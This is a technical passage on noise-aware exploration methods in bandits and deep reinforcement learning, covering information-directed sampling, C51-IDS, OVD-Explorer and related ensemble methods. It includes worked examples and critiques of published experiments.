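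UCB does not favor the less noisy version, because the two versions share both their mean and their past data and so have identical upper bounds. The noise of past payoffs affects the width of the bounds, but the rule ignores the noise of the next payoff. Thompson sampling has the same problem, because any guess it draws for the unknown means gives both versions the same value. Either method may take the noisy version every time, depending on how it breaks ties.

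In this problem the extra samples are wasted. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the quiet version and 2 in the noisy one, an agent needs 16 noisy payoffs to learn as much as it would from one quiet payoff. Kirschner and Krause simulated UCB and Thompson sampling, assuming that both algorithms always broke ties in favour of the noisy version, and performance worsened quickly as that version's noise increased. This is the worst way to break ties, but the ties would remain even if the agent knew the correct noise levels.

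### The ratio of regret to information

Information-directed sampling (IDS) considers how much the agent will learn from the next observation. For each action, it divides the squared expected regret by the information gain, then picks the action with the smallest ratio. IDS can therefore pick an action with a poor expected reward if it is informative enough, and it picks an uninformative action only if the expected regret is close to zero.

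Since the agent can't calculate its true regret, Kirschner and Krause use a conservative estimate. Suppose the agent's confidence interval for the mean of action x is m(x) ± βσ(x), where m(x) is the estimated mean and β sets the confidence level. The regret of x is then at most

Δ⁺(x) = max over x′ of [ m(x′) + βσ(x′) ] − [ m(x) − βσ(x) ],

the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of x. For the action UCB would choose, this comes to 2βσ(x). Their first measure of information is

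I(x) = log( 1 + σ(x)²/ρ(x)² ),

which for normal distributions is twice the information gain in nats. The factor of two affects every action equally. The deterministic version of IDS picks the action with the lowest value of Δ⁺(x)²/I(x).

The table applies this rule to the quiet and noisy options from the start of the section, after ten tries of each. Both have an estimated mean of 1, and β is 2. The third row adds a quiet version of the noisy option, with the same mean but a noise standard deviation of 0.5.

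| Action | σ | ρ | Δ⁺ | I | Δ⁺² / I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet option | 0.16 | 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.093 | 20.5 |
| Noisy option | 0.53 | 2 | 2.14 | 0.069 | 66.3 |
| Quiet version of the noisy option | 0.53 | 0.5 | 2.14 | 0.762 | 6.0 |

The noisy option and its quiet version tie for the highest upper bound, at 2.07, so UCB could take either. IDS takes the quiet version, which gives eleven times as much information for the same estimated regret. One payoff from the quiet version lowers the posterior variance from 0.29 to 0.13.

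### A regret bound in one step

A short argument shows why a small ratio leads to low regret. Let Δₜ be the true regret of the action taken in round t, Iₜ its information gain, and Ψₜ = Δₜ²/Iₜ their ratio. Then Δₜ = √Ψₜ · √Iₜ. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares, so for any deterministic rule

Regret(T) = Σ √Ψₜ √Iₜ ≤ √( Σ Ψₜ ) · √( Σ Iₜ ) ≤ √( G · Σ Ψₜ ),

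where G is the largest total amount of information the agent could collect in T rounds. In a linear bandit with d features, G grows only as d log T, because each payoff leaves less to learn from the next. If the ratios stay below some constant, regret therefore grows roughly as √T.

It remains to show that IDS keeps the ratios small. As long as the confidence intervals hold, Δ⁺ is at least the true regret, so a small estimated ratio guarantees a small true one. IDS picks the smallest estimated ratio of any action, which can't exceed the ratio of the action UCB would choose. For that action the ratio is

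4β²σ² / log(1 + σ²/ρ²),

and this is at most 8β²ρ² once the information gain has dropped below 1. Putting this into the inequality gives a regret of at most

βρ √( 8 G T ).

If several actions tie for the highest upper bound, ρ can be the noise of the least noisy one, and the IDS bound uses the largest such value over the run. In the duplicated problem, this value is the noise of a quiet version, however noisy the copies are. A bound for UCB based on the highest noise level of any action grows without limit as the copies get noisier. When all actions have the same noise, the IDS bound reduces to the usual one for UCB.

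The bound is a worst-case guarantee and reflects little of what IDS can do in other problems. It depends on the noise of the actions UCB would have chosen, even when IDS finds a more informative action. Kirschner and Krause say that a bound for more general patterns of noise would have to relate the sum of the ratios directly to the noise levels.

### Information about which action is best

The first two rows of the table show a weakness in this version of IDS. Without the quiet duplicate, IDS would pick the quiet option (ratio 20.5) over the noisy one (66.3), and if the estimated means stayed at 1, it would try the quiet option 34 more times before switching. But the agent already knows the quiet option's mean quite precisely, so it needs to learn about the noisy one to find out which is better.

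Russo and Van Roy (2014) introduced the original version of IDS in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*. Their agent starts with a probability distribution over possible worlds, so it can calculate its expected regret directly instead of using a conservative estimate. It counts only information about which action is best, so the information gain of action a is I(A*; Y), where A* is the best action and Y is the observation that follows a.

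In the two-option example, the next payoff from the noisy option provides about 0.020 nats of this kind of information, and the next payoff from the quiet option about 0.002. The options have equal estimated means and therefore equal expected regret, so the original IDS picks the noisy one. Total information gain is higher for the quiet option (0.047 nats against 0.034), but most of what the agent would learn from that option's next payoff is irrelevant to the choice.

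Russo and Van Roy illustrate irrelevant information with a shop that can show a customer any selection from n products. The customer picks her favourite of those on display, and the reward is 1 if she picks her first choice overall, 1/2 for her second, 1/3 for her third and so on. Displaying everything is always best, so there is nothing to learn about the right action. But an agent that values all information about her tastes will remove her favourite from the display to discover her second choice, then remove that too. With 100 products and a weight of 0.2 on each nat of information, it would show an inferior selection for nine rounds and lose about 7 in total reward. The original IDS displays everything from the start. Agents that receive information gain as a reward have the same problem, since they too may collect facts that don't help with the task.

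Another of their examples, like Lattimore and Szepesvári's linear bandit, includes an inferior action that is worth taking only for information. One of K actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An additional action gives at most 1/2, but its exact reward reveals which of the K actions is the good one. UCB and Thompson sampling never take it and try the others one at a time, which for K = 100 means about 50 failures on average. The original IDS takes the revealing action once and then the best action in every later round.

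Their regret bound has the same form as the one above, with the expected regret at most

√( Ψ · H(A*) · T ),

where Ψ is the average expected ratio and H(A*) is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about the best action. If rewards lie in a range of width 1, the ratio for IDS is never more than half the number of actions. For ten actions that are equally likely to be best, the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 339. In a linear bandit the ratio is at most half the number of features, so with three features the bound falls to about 186. Thompson sampling satisfies the same bounds, since the proof uses its ratio as a ceiling for that of IDS. The theory therefore guarantees that IDS is no worse in this sense, and the evidence that it is better comes from particular examples and simulations.

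The original version of IDS also needs to randomise. Suppose one action is known to succeed half the time, and another succeeds with probability 3/4 or 1/4. An agent that always makes the same choice given the same beliefs can have regret that grows in proportion to time. If it picks the known action at some level of belief, it learns nothing, so its beliefs never change and it keeps picking that action even if the other is better. If it never picks the known action, it keeps taking the other one even when that is worse. IDS instead chooses the probability distribution over actions that minimises the square of the average regret divided by the average information gain. When the agent believes the unknown action is better with probability p, and p is less than one third, IDS tries that action with probability p/(1 − 2p). This is 12.5 percent when p is 0.1 and about 1 percent when p is 0.01.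 IDS never needs to mix more than two actions in one round, however many are available.

Information about the best action can take a lot of computation to measure. Kirschner and Krause propose a substitute that takes less, which measures how much a payoff would reduce uncertainty about the mean of the action UCB would choose. In the table, UCB's choice is the noisy option or its quiet version. A payoff from the unrelated quiet option now scores zero, while the other two actions keep their scores of 0.069 and 0.762. IDS then chooses the quiet version if it is available and the noisy option otherwise. The regret bound above also covers this measure.

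### How well it works

Kirschner and Krause tested both measures on random linear problems with three features and 30 actions, averaging over 500 runs. With equal noise for all actions, IDS based on UCB's choice had almost the same regret as UCB. When the noise standard deviation varied between 0.1 and 1, IDS did better than UCB, even when UCB used the true noise levels to weight past payoffs. Weighting past data improves the estimates, and IDS improved on this by also choosing less noisy actions. The randomised version that counted all information explored too much when the noise was equal, probably because it kept collecting information about actions far from the best one.

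Piray compared several methods on problems with four drifting options. In the first column of the table below, two options have a noise variance of 9 and two have 900. In the second, two have a volatility of 1 and two have 100. In the third, both properties differ, but by smaller factors. The figures are discounted regret over 200 rounds with γ = 0.95, averaged over 1,000 runs. CAUSE, Piray's own method, uses a formula for a bonus that, like the optimal bonus, shrinks as noise rises.

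| Method | Noise differs | Volatility differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 84.5 | 323.3 | 59.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 104.8 | 141.8 | 56.7 |
| UCB | 100.1 | 139.5 | 47.4 |
| IDS | 87.5 | 115.4 | 43.4 |
| CAUSE | 74.0 | 103.3 | 39.2 |

When only the noise differed, UCB and Thompson sampling did worse than a greedy agent, which always took the action with the highest estimated mean. IDS did better than UCB and Thompson sampling, but no better than the greedy agent. Halving UCB's bonus made it perform as well as CAUSE in the other two columns, but no multiple of the bonus that Piray tried did so in the first column.

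Two features of this experiment put IDS at a disadvantage. First, the discount factor gives the agent an effective horizon of about 20 rounds, which CAUSE takes into account and IDS does not. Second, Piray's version of IDS counts information about each option's own mean, so it shares the weakness that Russo and Van Roy's version was meant to avoid. The results are good evidence that ignoring noise hurts performance over short horizons, but weaker evidence about IDS in general.

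### When the noise level is very low or unknown

IDS can favor a poor action because it has almost no noise. As ρ goes to zero, log(1 + σ²/ρ²) grows without limit, so the action's ratio can be tiny even if its regret is large. Kirschner and Krause acknowledge that giving an inferior action very little noise can degrade their methods.

The problem can continue after the first try. Suppose the only alternative to the noisy option is an unrelated action with an estimated mean of 0 and a noise standard deviation ρ of 0.001. One payoff determines the alternative's mean to within about 0.001. But after n tries its posterior variance is about ρ²/n, so I is about log(1 + 1/n), no matter how small ρ is. The second payoff still counts as a large gain because it halves the variance, even though the variance was already negligible. With β = 2 and the noisy option as in the table, deterministic IDS that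 counts all information would try the alternative 15 times before switching, at an expected loss of about 1 per try. Counting only information about UCB's choice prevents this if the actions are unrelated. If they are related, a nearly noiseless inferior action may be well worth taking, but IDS can still take it too often.

These calculations assume that the agent knows the noise levels. Kirschner and Krause assume this in their analysis and suggest estimating the variance from data in applications. An error in the estimate directly affects which action the agent chooses. If the first few payoffs from the noisy option happen to be close together and the agent estimates ρ at 0.2 instead of 2, the option's information score rises from 0.069 to 2.1, and its ratio drops by a factor of 30. IDS agents for Atari games have the same problem, but they use a neural network instead of a table of averages.

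If the true means drift, the agent also has to decide whether a surprising payoff came from noise or from a change in the mean. Piray simulated an agent that could not revise its noise estimate and so attributed most of the extra variation to drift. It explored the noisiest options 2.6 times as often as an agent that estimated both noise and drift.

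## Noise-aware exploration in deep reinforcement learning

For every action, IDS needs to know how uncertain the agent is about the action's mean payoff and how noisy the payoffs are. In a bandit, the agent can calculate both from past payoffs. An agent that learns a video game from screen images rarely sees the same image twice, so a neural network has to estimate both for states the agent has never visited. In 2018, Nikolov and colleagues designed C51-IDS to do this. To their knowledge, it was the first IDS algorithm practical enough for large state spaces.

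### Ten value estimates and one return distribution

C51-IDS extends the deep Q-network (DQN), which passes screen images through a stack of convolutional layers and outputs one estimate of Q(s, a) for each action. In C51-IDS, ten separate output branches, or heads, share the same convolutional layers, and each head k produces its own estimate Qₖ(s, a). The agent takes their average m and their variance:

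σ²(s, a) = (1/10) Σₖ ( Qₖ(s, a) − m(s, a) )².

This variance, a form of ensemble disagreement, stands in for the posterior variance. The ten heads come from an earlier agent, Bootstrapped DQN. All ten learn from the same data, whereas a statistical bootstrap would normally resample the data for each head. They differ because each starts from different random weights and learns from targets based on its own earlier estimates. The heads tend to agree where data are plentiful and keep their initial differences where data are scarce. However, σ is not guaranteed to be the right size. If all ten heads fit the same few lucky payoffs, they can agree on an average that is too high.

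An eleventh head estimates the noise using C51, an algorithm that learns a return distribution by assigning a probability to each of 51 equally spaced values between −10 and 10. The agent then calculates the variance of this distribution, Var Z(s, a). In a bandit, the relevant noise is the variance of a single reward, but here the agent is learning about returns, so the noise also includes randomness in later rewards, transitions and the agent's own actions.

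The agent then applies the deterministic IDS rule, using the confidence interval m ± βσ with β = 0.1. It picks the action with the smallest ratio of squared estimated regret to log(1 + σ²/ρ²) and adds no random exploration.

### Why the agent rescales the noise

Return variances differ greatly between games, depending on the size of the rewards and on how random the game and the policy are. Nikolov and colleagues therefore divide each action's variance by the average over all actions in the same state:

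ρ²(s, a) = Var Z(s, a) / average over a′ of Var Z(s, a′).

The logarithm in the information gain makes the scale of the noise important. When ρ² is much larger than σ², the information gain is close to σ²/ρ², so multiplying every action's noise by ten doesn't change how the actions rank. When ρ² is much smaller than σ², the logarithm shrinks the differences between actions, and the agent mostly picks the one with the lowest estimated regret. Without rescaling, the same agent could explore very differently in two games whose noise differs in scale. The rescaled version also did better in experiments.

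Rescaling discards the absolute level of noise, so ρ² takes the same values in a state where every action is extremely noisy as in one where every action is equally quiet. C51-IDS can choose the quieter of two actions, but it does not explore less in a state where all actions are noisy.

Suppose two actions each have an average estimate of 5 and a disagreement σ of 0.5, but their return variances are 1 and 4. After rescaling, ρ² is 0.4 for the first and 1.6 for the second. The information gains are 0.49 and 0.15, so the agent picks the first action, which is less noisy. With β = 0.1, it would still pick that action if its average estimate were up to 0.08 lower, so the noise estimate changes the choice only when the two value estimates are close.

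Nikolov and colleagues also set a minimum of 0.25 for ρ², a rule of thumb, so that no action counts as less than a quarter as noisy as the average action in the same state. This limits the tendency of IDS to favour inferior actions that have almost no noise. *Towards Regret Guarantees for One-Step Lookahead Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a similar fault in methods that search for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. In one of these methods, joint entropy search, a candidate point's score can go to infinity as the noise variance approaches zero, which can make the method explore too much.

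### Results on Atari games

Nikolov and colleagues tested the agent on 55 Atari games, with three random seeds and 200 million frames of training per game. They compared it with DQN-IDS, which sets ρ² to 1 for every action and so ignores differences in noise. They scored each agent by its best evaluation during training, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
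|---|---|---|
| DQN | 232% | 79% |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 553% | 139% |
| C51 | 721% | 178% |
| DQN-IDS (constant noise) | 757% | 187% |
| QR-DQN | 888% | 193% |
| IQN | 1,048% | 218% |
| C51-IDS (estimated noise) | 1,058% | 253% |

QR-DQN and IQN also learn return distributions, and IQN uses its distribution to choose actions in a risk-sensitive way. IQN's mean score is 10 points below C51-IDS's, which is too small a gap to rank the two, especially since the published IQN scores come from a single seed. Bootstrapped DQN has the same ten heads as DQN-IDS but explores by Thompson sampling, picking one head at random and following it. DQN-IDS scores 204 points higher, which suggests that IDS helps even without a noise estimate, although the two agents also used different optimisers.

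The comparison between DQN-IDS and C51-IDS is the most informative about noise. The mean rises by 301 points, but four games (Asterix, Gopher, James Bond and Assault) account for about 266 of them. The median, which a few very high scores can't distort, rises from 187% to 253%. On raw scores, C51-IDS did better in 34 games, did worse in 15 and tied in six. The improvement is therefore fairly broad, though much smaller in most games than the mean suggests. Both agents scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare. Removing the minimum of 0.25 changed the mean by only 23 points, so the result does not depend on it.

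C51-IDS also has a head that learns the return distribution, which DQN-IDS lacks. Learning this distribution can improve an agent even if its exploration stays the same. C51, for example, scores far higher than DQN, although both explore by taking occasional random actions. To limit this confound, Nikolov and colleagues prevented the extra head from changing the shared convolutional layers and evaluated both agents using only the average of the ten value heads. The return distribution can therefore affect the score only by changing which actions the agent tries during training.

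It's less clear why those actions were better. Atari games have little randomness, so much of the estimated noise probably comes from the agent's changing policy. Replacing a constant with a number that varies between actions also makes the agent's behaviour more varied, which might help by itself. A control agent with equally variable but meaningless noise estimates would have shown whether the improvement came from the noise estimates or from the added variation.

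### Optimism with continuous actions

IDS computes a ratio for every action, which is impossible when actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints. The agent could restrict each joint to a few settings, but eight joints with three settings each already give 6,561 combinations. In *OVD-Explorer*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a discretised version of IDS on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where it scored 503, compared with 7,382 for their own method. The low score reflects the number of combinations and is not evidence against IDS as a principle.

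Most agents for continuous control use actor-critic methods. One network, the actor, outputs a normal distribution over actions, and another, the critic, estimates their values. A widely used version, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate values.

Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, identified two reasons why such agents explore inefficiently. First, the actor follows the lower estimate, so a false peak in that estimate makes it concentrate on nearby actions and miss the ones that would expose the error. Second, the actor's normal distribution is symmetric, so it samples equally on both sides of its current mean, even though earlier versions of the policy have usually explored one side already.

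Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), keeps the cautious estimate for training but collects data with a more optimistic policy. From the two critics' estimates Q₁ and Q₂ it computes

m = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2, σ = |Q₁ − Q₂|/2, UCB = m + βσ.

OAC then shifts the mean of the actor's distribution in a direction that raises this upper bound, without changing the distribution's spread. A limit δ on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and shifted policies determines the size of the shift. For a one-dimensional action, the shift is √(2δ) standard deviations of the actor's distribution, however steeply the bound rises. The difference between the critics measures their disagreement about the mean return, and OAC does not account for noise.

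### The objective of OVD-Explorer

OVD-Explorer was designed to add that allowance. It too has two critics, but each learns a return distribution in the form of 20 quantiles. The noise ρ² is the variance across quantiles after averaging the critics, and σ² is the variance between the critics, averaged over quantiles. From these the method builds two normal distributions with the same variance ρ²:

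- an optimistic return distribution Z̄(s, a), with mean m + βσ
- a cautious return distribution Z(s, a), with mean m − βσ.

The objective is the mutual information between the policy's action and the optimistic return, added up over all actions a′:

F(s) = ∫ I( Z̄(s, a′) ; π(· | s) ) da′.

Liu and colleagues approximate this in three steps. First, they assume that learning the optimistic return z̄ of one action changes only the probability of that action. This gives

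F(s) = ∫ E[ p(a | z̄) log ( p(a | z̄) / π(a | s) ) ] da.

Next they need the probability p(a | z̄) of taking action a given its optimistic return. They reason that an actual return cannot exceed its upper bound, so they weight the policy by the probability that a return drawn from the cautious distribution falls below z̄. Writing this probability as Φ_Z(z̄), they set

p(a | z̄) ≈ π(a | s) Φ_Z(z̄) / C,

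where C is a constant, set to 0.5 in the experiments. Substituting this into the previous formula gives the final objective,

F(s) ≈ (1/C) E[ Φ_Z(z̄) log ( Φ_Z(z̄) / C ) ],

averaged over the policy's actions and over draws of z̄.

The derivation is not rigorous. The first step works for a finite list of actions, but for continuous actions the integrand would be zero except where a = a′, so the integral would be zero too. In the second step, the normalizing factor would generally depend on z̄, so it isn't a constant. The result is best treated as a plausible score for actions, not as a measured amount of information.

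The score does have a simple form. At the mean of the optimistic distribution, z̄ = m + βσ, which lies 2βσ above the cautious mean. The probability of a cautious return below it is therefore

Φ( 2βσ / ρ ),

where Φ without a subscript is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The score rises with epistemic uncertainty and falls with noise. It depends on the same ratio σ/ρ as the information gain in IDS, and so ranks actions in the same order. Unlike the IDS ratio, it contains no estimate of regret. The average value m has cancelled out, and an agent that followed this score alone would ignore expected reward.

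The score also levels off quickly. With β = 3.2, as in the experiments, it is 0.63 at σ = 0.05ρ, 0.74 at σ = 0.1ρ and 0.97 at σ = 0.3ρ. Once σ exceeds 0.5ρ, the score is above 0.999, and further differences in noise barely change it.

### How much noise avoidance survives in the update

OVD-Explorer does not search for the action with the highest score. Like OAC, it starts from the mean action a₀ of the actor and takes one step:

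a₀ + α E[ w · ∂z̄/∂a ], with w = 1 + ln( Φ_Z(z̄) / C ).

The step size α is 0.05 in most experiments. An exact gradient step on Φ(2βσ/ρ) would follow the derivative of σ/ρ. With a prime for the derivative with respect to the action, this is

( σ′ρ − σρ′ ) / ρ².

The term −σρ′ pushes the agent away from actions with more noise. The appendix to *OVD-Explorer* omits this term because it differentiates only the sampled optimistic return z̄ and treats the cautious distribution as fixed. It also derives a w that includes the probability density of the cautious distribution, then leaves the density out of the final formula. Since a density is positive, omitting it at a single value of z̄ changes the length of the step but not its direction.

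At the optimistic mean, the update that remains is

α w ( m′ + βσ′ ).

Noise affects the step only through w. With C = 0.5, w ranges from 1 when the noise is very large to 1.69 when there is none. A very noisy region can therefore shorten the step by up to 41 percent, but it can't reverse the agent's direction.

For example, suppose σ is 1 and ρ is 5 at the current action. Moving right raises σ by 0.1 and ρ by 2 per unit of distance, and leaves the average value unchanged. The ratio σ/ρ falls to the right, so moving left improves the objective. But the update uses only the rise in σ, so it moves the action 0.025 to the right.

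Random samples of z̄ may make this worse. If each sample is m + βσ + ρε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the gradient passes through ρ, the sample's derivative contains ρ′ε. Positive values of ε also produce larger weights w, so the average of wε is positive, which biases the update towards noisier actions. The variant that replaces the cautious normal distribution with quantiles has the same limitation, since those quantiles affect only w.

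In practice, OVD-Explorer moves in nearly the same direction as OAC. They differ mainly in step length, which is proportional to the slope of the upper bound in OVD-Explorer and fixed by the divergence limit in OAC.

### GridChaos

Liu and colleagues tested OVD-Explorer against two baselines that use the same kind of critics. DSAC is SAC with return distributions, and DOAC adds OAC's optimistic shift to DSAC. DSAC has no explicit optimism, but it may not be a neutral baseline, because *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) cites evidence that DSAC explores to some extent on its own.

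In the first test, GridChaos, the agent moves around a room by choosing an angle and a distance. It receives a reward of 100 for reaching a goal in the top right corner within about 100 steps, and nothing otherwise. Random noise disturbs each movement by an amount that depends on the part of the room. The table gives the average return over five seeds, so each fully successful seed adds 20 to the average. The first row is the standard setting. In the last four rows, the noise is higher on the side of the room with the goal.

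| Noise on goal's side | Noise on far side | DSAC | DOAC | OVD-Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 59.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20.6 | 39.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 40.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 20.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 20.1 | 19.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 0.005 | 0.001 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |

In the standard setting, about three of OVD-Explorer's five runs learned to reach the goal, and none of DSAC's did. If the two methods were equally good and three of the ten runs succeeded, the chance that all three would be OVD-Explorer's is one in twelve. The pattern across rows is stronger evidence than any one row. OVD-Explorer has its largest lead over DOAC where the far side is very noisy, and almost no lead where the noise is tiny. With more noise around the goal, it matches DOAC in two settings and gains about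 one successful run in each of the other two.

A variant without the pessimistic shift, whose second distribution has mean m instead of m − βσ, scored 40, 20, 60 and 20 in those last four settings. Liu and colleagues suggest that less pessimism may help when the agent has to explore noisy areas. But over the four settings combined, the variant succeeded in only about one more run out of twenty.

Maps of visited positions from one trial fit the intended explanation, with OVD-Explorer spending most of its time on the quieter side while DSAC and DOAC stayed on the noisy one. But the noise estimate is unlikely to explain how OVD-Explorer first found the goal, which it did by epoch 229 in the standard setting, compared with epoch 1,222 for DOAC. The task gives zero reward until an agent reaches the goal. Before then, apart from a bonus for random actions that DSAC includes in its returns, the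 critics have no varying returns from which to learn where movement is noisy.

Liu and colleagues observed this delay. In a trial where the agent rarely reached the goal before epoch 1,000, the estimated noise stayed very low until then, and epistemic uncertainty guided exploration. By epoch 1,240 of 1,250, the estimate was correctly higher on the noisy side. In another trial, with more noise around the goal, the objective eventually favoured moving away from it.

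### Noisy robot control

The second set of tests uses simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark and adds random noise to each state transition, with ten runs per task. The scores below are for the quantile variant of OVD-Explorer.

| Noisy task | DSAC | DOAC | OVD-Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 465 | 345 | 514 |
| HalfCheetah | 432 | 402 | 454 |
| Hopper | 239 | 253 | 239 |
| Pusher | −27 | −30 | −26 |
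| Inverted double pendulum | 933 | 382 | 934 |
| Average | 408 | 270 | 423 |

DOAC's average on the noisy tasks is 153 points below OVD-Explorer's, and the pendulum accounts for 110 of those points. DOAC also does badly on the pendulum without added noise, scoring 5,799 against 8,917 for DSAC and 9,355 for OVD-Explorer, so noise cannot be the only cause of its low score there. Without the pendulum, the averages on the noisy tasks are 277 for DSAC, 242 for DOAC and 295 for OVD-Explorer. DOAC has the best score on noisy Hopper.

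OVD-Explorer's average is 4 percent higher than DSAC's on the five noisy tasks and 15 percent higher on five standard tasks without added noise. These averages mix tasks with very different scales, and HalfCheetah accounts for about two thirds of the gain on the standard tasks. Still, if OVD-Explorer succeeded mainly by avoiding noise, its advantage should be larger on the noisy tasks.

OVD-Explorer's clearest gains under noise are on Ant. With episodes of 100 steps, its normal-distribution variant scored 524 against 465 for DSAC, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). Its lead was also significant at 250 steps. At 750 and 1,000 steps, the better OVD-Explorer variant still had a higher average than DSAC, but the differences were not significant at the usual 5 percent level. Liu and colleagues had to reduce the step size α from 0.05 to 0.005 and 0.001 for these longer episodes,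 and they conclude that exploration should be more cautious in harder tasks.

That finding matters for the comparison with DOAC. Liu and colleagues chose OVD-Explorer's settings by grid search but took DOAC's from OAC's published code, where β is 4.66 and δ is 23.53. In one dimension, this δ corresponds to shifting the actor's distribution by almost seven standard deviations, so DOAC may simply have been taking steps that were too large.

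The comparison with DSAC tests the optimistic shift as a whole, and the comparison with DOAC changes the step rule, the level of optimism and the use of the noise estimate at once. Isolating the effect of noise-awareness would require running OVD-Explorer with w held constant and everything else unchanged. The experiments support a modest, well-tuned optimistic shift for these tasks, but they do not show that the noise estimate caused the improvement.

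### How good a return distribution is as a noise estimate

C51-IDS and OVD-Explorer both treat the spread of a learned return distribution as noise. That spread approaches the true variability of the returns with enough data and a stable policy, but early in training it also includes estimation error. *ADDQ* (2025) calculates this error for a simple bandit with normally distributed rewards, where the variance of N samples is correct on average but has a variance of 2ρ⁴/(N − 1). The typical error is half the true noise variance ρ² after nine samples and a tenth of it after about 200.

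A network that fits the data badly causes a different error. *Position* (2025) trained a deep ensemble, in which each network predicts both an average and a noise level, on artificial data. In one region the data had almost no noise, but the function was too complex for the networks to fit well. The ensemble's noise estimates there included this misfit, and its estimated epistemic uncertainty was low. Both errors lower σ²/ρ², so an agent that explores according to this ratio could neglect the places where its model is wrong.

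### Noise-aware replay

Researchers have since also used the ratio of epistemic uncertainty to noise to choose which past experiences an agent learns from. Many deep agents store their experience in a buffer and replay parts of it during training. Prioritised replay favours experiences with a large prediction error, so it keeps replaying noisy ones even after the agent has learned their average.

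Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, use an ensemble of ten return distributions to correct this. The variance of all quantiles from all members splits exactly into two parts. The noise A is the variance across quantiles after averaging the members, and the disagreement E is the variance between members, averaged over quantiles. If every member makes the same mistake, E is zero, so they add the squared distance δ² between the ensemble's average and its learning target. Each experience then gets the priority

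½ log( 1 + (δ² + E) / A ).

Because the learning target is noisy, δ² doesn't vanish when learning is complete. For an experience the agent has already learned, δ² is on average about as large as A, so their ratio is about 1 whether the noise is large or small. Dividing by A therefore removes the preference for noisy experiences. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues report that using δ² + E as the priority without this division did not work well in practice.

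They first tested the method on a bandit whose five arms have the same average reward but increasing noise. Replay based on prediction error chose the noisiest arms too often, whereas the new priority did about as well as one based on the true error of each estimate. On 57 Atari games, with three seeds, an agent using the new priority also achieved a higher median score than a control agent that had the same ensemble and return distributions and differed only in using prediction error as its priority. This comparison isolates the use of the uncertainty estimates better than any of the OVD-Explorer experiments. But it tests how an agent learns from data it already has, and both agents explored by occasionally taking random actions.

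### Ensembles since 2025

In newer work, agents also obtain the two quantities in different ways. *CIG* (2026) rewards an agent for information gain and estimates noise from the errors that remain after an ensemble has learned to predict the agent's surroundings. In small grid worlds with a noisy TV, its agent kept completing the tasks, while methods without an ensemble almost never did. An agent rewarded only for ensemble disagreement also kept succeeding, so an explicit noise estimate was not essential in these grid worlds.

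*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) applies IDS to training language models with human feedback. It adds an ensemble of 100 small members to a reward model of about nine billion parameters and uses their disagreement to choose which responses people compare. Each member combines a fixed random network with a trained one, which preserves some disagreement where data are scarce.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) identifies three reasons this design is often unreliable when the ensemble estimates long-term value. The disagreement can disappear in regions without data. The fixed random function can leak into the learning targets, where it acts like a random reward. And because the exploration bonus keeps changing as the agent learns, the networks can gradually lose their ability to adapt.

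Their algorithm, DEVOTE, addresses each problem. It uses smoother random functions whose variation the designer can control, and it periodically moves the exploration networks partway back towards random weights. To stop the leak, it trains separate networks for reward and uncertainty. One network learns to cancel the fixed random function g(s, a) at the states and actions the agent has visited. The absolute value of what remains measures local novelty, and another network adds up the novelty the agent can expect to reach later.

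The cancelling network's target, −g(s, a), is the same on every visit however random the action's rewards are, so the local measure can fall to zero. DEVOTE thus avoids one cause of fixation on noise without estimating the noise. As in count-based exploration, the measure depends on how well the agent's visits have covered an action, so two equally familiar actions get about the same bonus even if one is much noisier. Unlike IDS, DEVOTE therefore does not favour less noisy samples. It also does not give a noisy action the extra tries it needs for an accurate average. As with visit counts, a noisy TV that produced endless new images could still attract the agent.

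In tests without reward, DEVOTE visited more of the available states than four other methods in a spiral maze and with a simulated running robot, and matched the best of them in a third environment. It also earned the highest return in two difficult control tasks that combined frequent small rewards with a hard-to-find goal. Each result is an average over five seeds. None of the five environments was designed to test noise, so the results support DEVOTE's estimates of epistemic uncertainty but don't show how it would perform where some regions are much noisier than others.

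## Surprise, entropy and information gain as rewards

In the tests of DEVOTE without external reward, the agents explored only to earn an intrinsic reward, which an agent calculates from its own observations. An agent can maximise such a reward perfectly and still explore badly. Assuming that the agent has exact beliefs about every world it considers possible and plans without error helps identify which rewards have this fault, because any failure must then come from the reward.

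Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to an observation. An outcome forecast at 50 percent has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one forecast at 1 percent has 4.6 nats. An agent's expected surprise equals the entropy of its forecast, so an agent that plans to maximise surprise also maximises entropy. Information gain is smaller because it leaves out the entropy that comes from noise.

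Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, write the information an observation gives about the true model of the environment as the average of

log p(observation | true model) − log p(observation | history).

The second part, with its minus sign, is the surprise. The first part is negative if outcomes are random, and on average it exactly cancels the surprise that noise causes. In a deterministic environment, the true model gives the actual outcome a probability of 1, so the first part is zero and surprise alone measures information correctly. In a random environment, an agent that leaves out the first part is attracted to noise.

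### A coin of unknown bias

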